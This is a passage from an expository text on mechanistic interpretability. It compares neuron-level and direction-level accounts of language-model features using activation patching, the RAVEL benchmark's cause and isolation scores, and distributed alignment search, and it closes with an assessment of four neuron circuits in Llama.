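With the same numbers, a failed patching experiment would be more informative than a successful one. The probability that a small set fails to carry most of the effect is 0.1 if the neurons are units and 0.4 if they are mixtures, so a failure would lower the probability of "units" from 0.50 to 0.20.

The starting probability also matters. Someone who starts at 0.20 because they find the capacity argument for superposition convincing would reach 0.27 after the patching result and 0.75 after the specificity test. They would still disagree with someone who started at 0.50, but by less than before.

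Repeating the patching experiment on similar prompts adds little evidence, because if patching a mixed neuron works on one prompt from a template, it will probably work on the others for the same reason. If we treated ten such successes as independent, we would wrongly multiply the odds by 1.5 ten times and reach a probability of 0.98.

The most important assumption is that a mixture would pass the specificity test with probability only 0.1. If the test covers only a few related tasks, that probability might be 0.6, and passing would raise the probability that the neurons are interpretable units from 0.60 to only 0.67. One could estimate a mixture's chance of passing by running the same test on small networks whose features are known and counting how often mixed neurons pass.

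### Cause and isolation

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measures specificity with two scores. The benchmark covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with at least four attributes, such as a city's country, language, continent and time zone.

Suppose that someone claims to have found the part of Llama-2-7B's activations that represents a city's continent. The test copies that part from a prompt about Tokyo into two prompts about Paris:

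1. After "Paris is in the continent of", the answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia". The *cause* score is the share of such prompts on which the answer changes as predicted.
2. After "People in Paris speak", the answer should remain "French". The *isolation* score is the share of prompts about other attributes on which the answer stays the same.

The overall score is the average of the cause and isolation scores. An intervention that never changed any answer could therefore score up to 50, with 0 for cause and 100 for isolation. Reporting both scores makes such cases visible.

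Huang and colleagues compared several ways of selecting the part to copy. They trained a mask to select single coordinates and used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find directions. They trained each method in two versions, one that rewarded only cause and one that also rewarded isolation. The table gives the overall scores on new wordings and on cities and other things absent from training.

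| What the test copies | New things | New wordings |
|---|---|---|
| The whole vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| SAE features | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Single coordinates, trained for cause | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Single coordinates, trained for both | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS directions, trained for cause | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| DAS directions, trained for both | 60.1 | 65.6 |

Directions isolated attributes best and gained more from the extra training than single coordinates did. Selecting more dimensions generally raised the cause score and lowered the isolation score, so a method can get a high cause score simply by copying many dimensions.

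The single coordinates here belong to the residual stream, so we would expect this result even if MLP neurons were excellent units. The comparison also put SAEs at a disadvantage, because their features were chosen using a classifier that predicted each attribute, while the masks and directions were trained on the interventions themselves. Mueller and colleagues later removed that disadvantage and found the same ranking on questions about cities.

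A low isolation score can reflect a problem with the test rather than the units. None of the five methods trained with labels or interventions could cleanly separate a city's country from its language, but the two are related. If Paris were in Japan, its people would probably speak Japanese. Similarly, changing whether a subject is plural ought to change later pronouns as well as the verb. An isolation test for agreement neurons should therefore use behaviour that ought not to change, such as verb tense or the sentence's topic.

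The evaluation should also include text far from the task, such as computer code, other languages and rare names. *RAVEL* checks only other attributes of the same city, so a coordinate that represented both continents and closing brackets could get a perfect score.

### Neurons or a rotated subspace

Isolation scores can show that a set of neurons carries too much information, but not where the wanted information is. *Causal abstraction* is a way to investigate that. A researcher writes down a simple algorithm, with named variables, that might describe the network, and proposes which part of the network plays the role of each variable. For the questions about months, the algorithm could add the offset to the month's number and then convert the sum to a month. The researcher might then test whether certain neurons hold the sum.

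The researcher then runs two questions. In the algorithm, they replace the sum for the first question with the sum for the second. In the network, they copy the proposed neurons' values from the second question's run into the first's. If those neurons hold the sum, the algorithm and the network should now give the same answer. The share of cases in which they do is the *interchange intervention accuracy*. Méloux and colleagues explain that a perfect score for every variable means that all possible interventions have the same effect in the algorithm and the network.

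DAS extends this test to variables that don't line up with neurons. It looks for a rotation of the activation space in which a few of the new axes hold the variable. Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced it in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) to replace brute-force search over possible alignments. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as patching in a transformed basis, where each variable has its own perpendicular subspace and another subspace holds activity that doesn't affect behaviour.

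Let $h_o$ be the activations on the original prompt and $h_c$ those on the other prompt, and let the columns of $R$ be perpendicular unit vectors. DAS replaces $h_o$ with

$$h = h_o + R\,(R^{\top}h_c - R^{\top}h_o)$$

and adjusts $R$ by gradient descent until the model gives the answers that the algorithm predicts. If every column of $R$ is the axis of a single neuron, the formula just copies those neurons' values. Patching neurons is therefore a special case of DAS, which makes a direct comparison possible.

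To compare neurons with directions, one would apply distributed alignment search (DAS) to an MLP's hidden activations and train a mask that selects as many neurons as DAS uses directions. If the neurons do as well as the directions on new prompts, rotating away from the neuron axes gains nothing. If the directions do much better, the variable is probably encoded in directions that combine many neurons. The comparison has to use new prompts because DAS could always choose the neuron axes, so it should never do worse than the neurons on the training prompts. DAS also needs the right number of directions, which researchers originally had to find by trial and error. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaced that search with a mask learned during training.

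A high DAS score isn't enough to establish what a subspace represents. Geiger and colleagues ran two experiments. In one, they found a perfect alignment for whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "animal". But they could split that subspace into parts that represented the identities of the words, so although the network seemed to have a variable for the relation, it might have been storing the two words. In the other experiment, on whether two things are equal, they found a representation that couldn't be split this way.

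### When a neuron account and a feature account agree

The neuron view and the feature view can both be right about the same behaviour. If a feature's direction lies almost entirely on five neurons that carry nothing else, "these five neurons" and "this direction" describe nearly the same thing. They describe different things when the neurons also carry another feature.

In an invented example, two neurons represent two features, "plural" along the direction $(0.8, 0.6)$ and "computer code" along the perpendicular direction $(0.6, -0.8)$. The prompts in an agreement task contain no code. Copying both neurons' activations from a plural prompt to a singular one changes them from $(0, 0)$ to $(0.8, 0.6)$, and copying only the component along the "plural" direction makes the same change. No experiment on this task can show whether the unit is the pair of neurons or the "plural" direction.

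Now take a singular prompt that does contain code, and copy from a plural prompt that doesn't.

| What the experimenter copies | New activations | Strength of "plural" | Strength of "code" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0.6, −0.8) | 0 | 1 |
| Both neurons | (0.8, 0.6) | 1 | 0 |
| The "plural" direction | (1.4, −0.2) | 1 | 1 |
| The first neuron only | (0.8, −0.8) | 0.16 | 1.12 |

Copying both neurons transfers the plural but erases the code, while copying the direction transfers the plural and leaves the code intact. If the neurons represented only "plural", copying them would not have erased the code. The two accounts therefore predict different results on text where another feature varies on the same neurons. Here the rotation separates the features perfectly because there are only two of them, but no rotation could perfectly separate three features on two neurons.

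In Pythia-1B's agreement circuit, individual neurons and a direction work together. Ten neurons at the subject pass on its grammatical number, an attention head carries that information to the end of the sentence, and eight more neurons help determine the verb. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* used DAS to find one direction in the head's 256-dimensional output that accounts for the whole head's effect. Copying this direction moved the verb preference by 71 percent of the full amount, compared with 68 percent for the entire output, and copying the other 255 dimensions had almost no effect. The paper also used DAS to find some of the candidate neurons, by checking which ones write along the direction for number.

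The 28 addition neurons are a similar case, since Feucht and colleagues selected them for writing into a subspace that DAS had found. That subspace has 16 of the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions, so a random direction would typically have about 0.06 of its length in it. Their cutoff was 0.4, so the neurons are clearly connected to the sum. But 0.4 of the length is only 16 percent of the *squared* length, which means a neuron could pass the cutoff with most of its output outside the subspace, and the cutoff alone doesn't show what that part of the output does.

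The evidence for the direction account of addition is also incomplete. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on plain sums to find the directions for each Fourier period, then used those directions to change Llama's answers about months, weekdays and hours. This is good evidence that Llama reuses the directions across tasks, but the researchers had to make the signal ten times its normal size. They suggest that the features alone may not fully override later computation.

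### Four cases

The table applies the five claims to the agreement circuit in Llama, the addition neurons, the group that makes Llama choose a vowel after "an", and the capital-question neurons.

| Claim | Agreement, about 200 neurons | Addition, 28 neurons | "An" + vowel, 6 neurons | Capital questions, 12 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sufficiency | Yes, with attention intact | Mostly, within one layer | Yes, within six layers | No evidence |
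| Content | Yes | Yes | Likely, but needs copying | None found |
| Reuse | New sentences from the same templates | Yes, on four kinds of sum and new wordings | Yes, on ordinary text | The effect recurs, but without content |
| Meaning | Clear for some neurons, not for the strongest | Clear for groups within arithmetic | Clear for the group after "an" | None found |

The agreement circuit gets a "yes" for content because Arora and colleagues replaced neurons with their averages, which removes only what varies between prompts. That could be the grammatical number or the particular noun, but for many of the neurons, their descriptions suggest number. The evidence for the circuit is weakest on reuse. Results from Pythia-1B make it more plausible that Llama's agreement neurons also work in ordinary prose, but Pythia-1B is a different and smaller model.

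Shilov and colleagues tested the "an" group only by setting its six neurons to zero, so what information their values carry still needs to be tested. Copying the values from one prompt ending in "an" to another should hardly change the prediction. Copying them from a prompt ending in "a" to one ending in "an" should make words beginning with a consonant more likely. If neither copy had any effect, the group would be in the same position as Yavuz's 12 neurons.

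None of the four cases has passed a thorough test of what its neurons mean. For the addition and "an" neurons, such a test would require recording what each neuron responds to in text without sums or articles, and checking what else changes after overwriting the neuron there.
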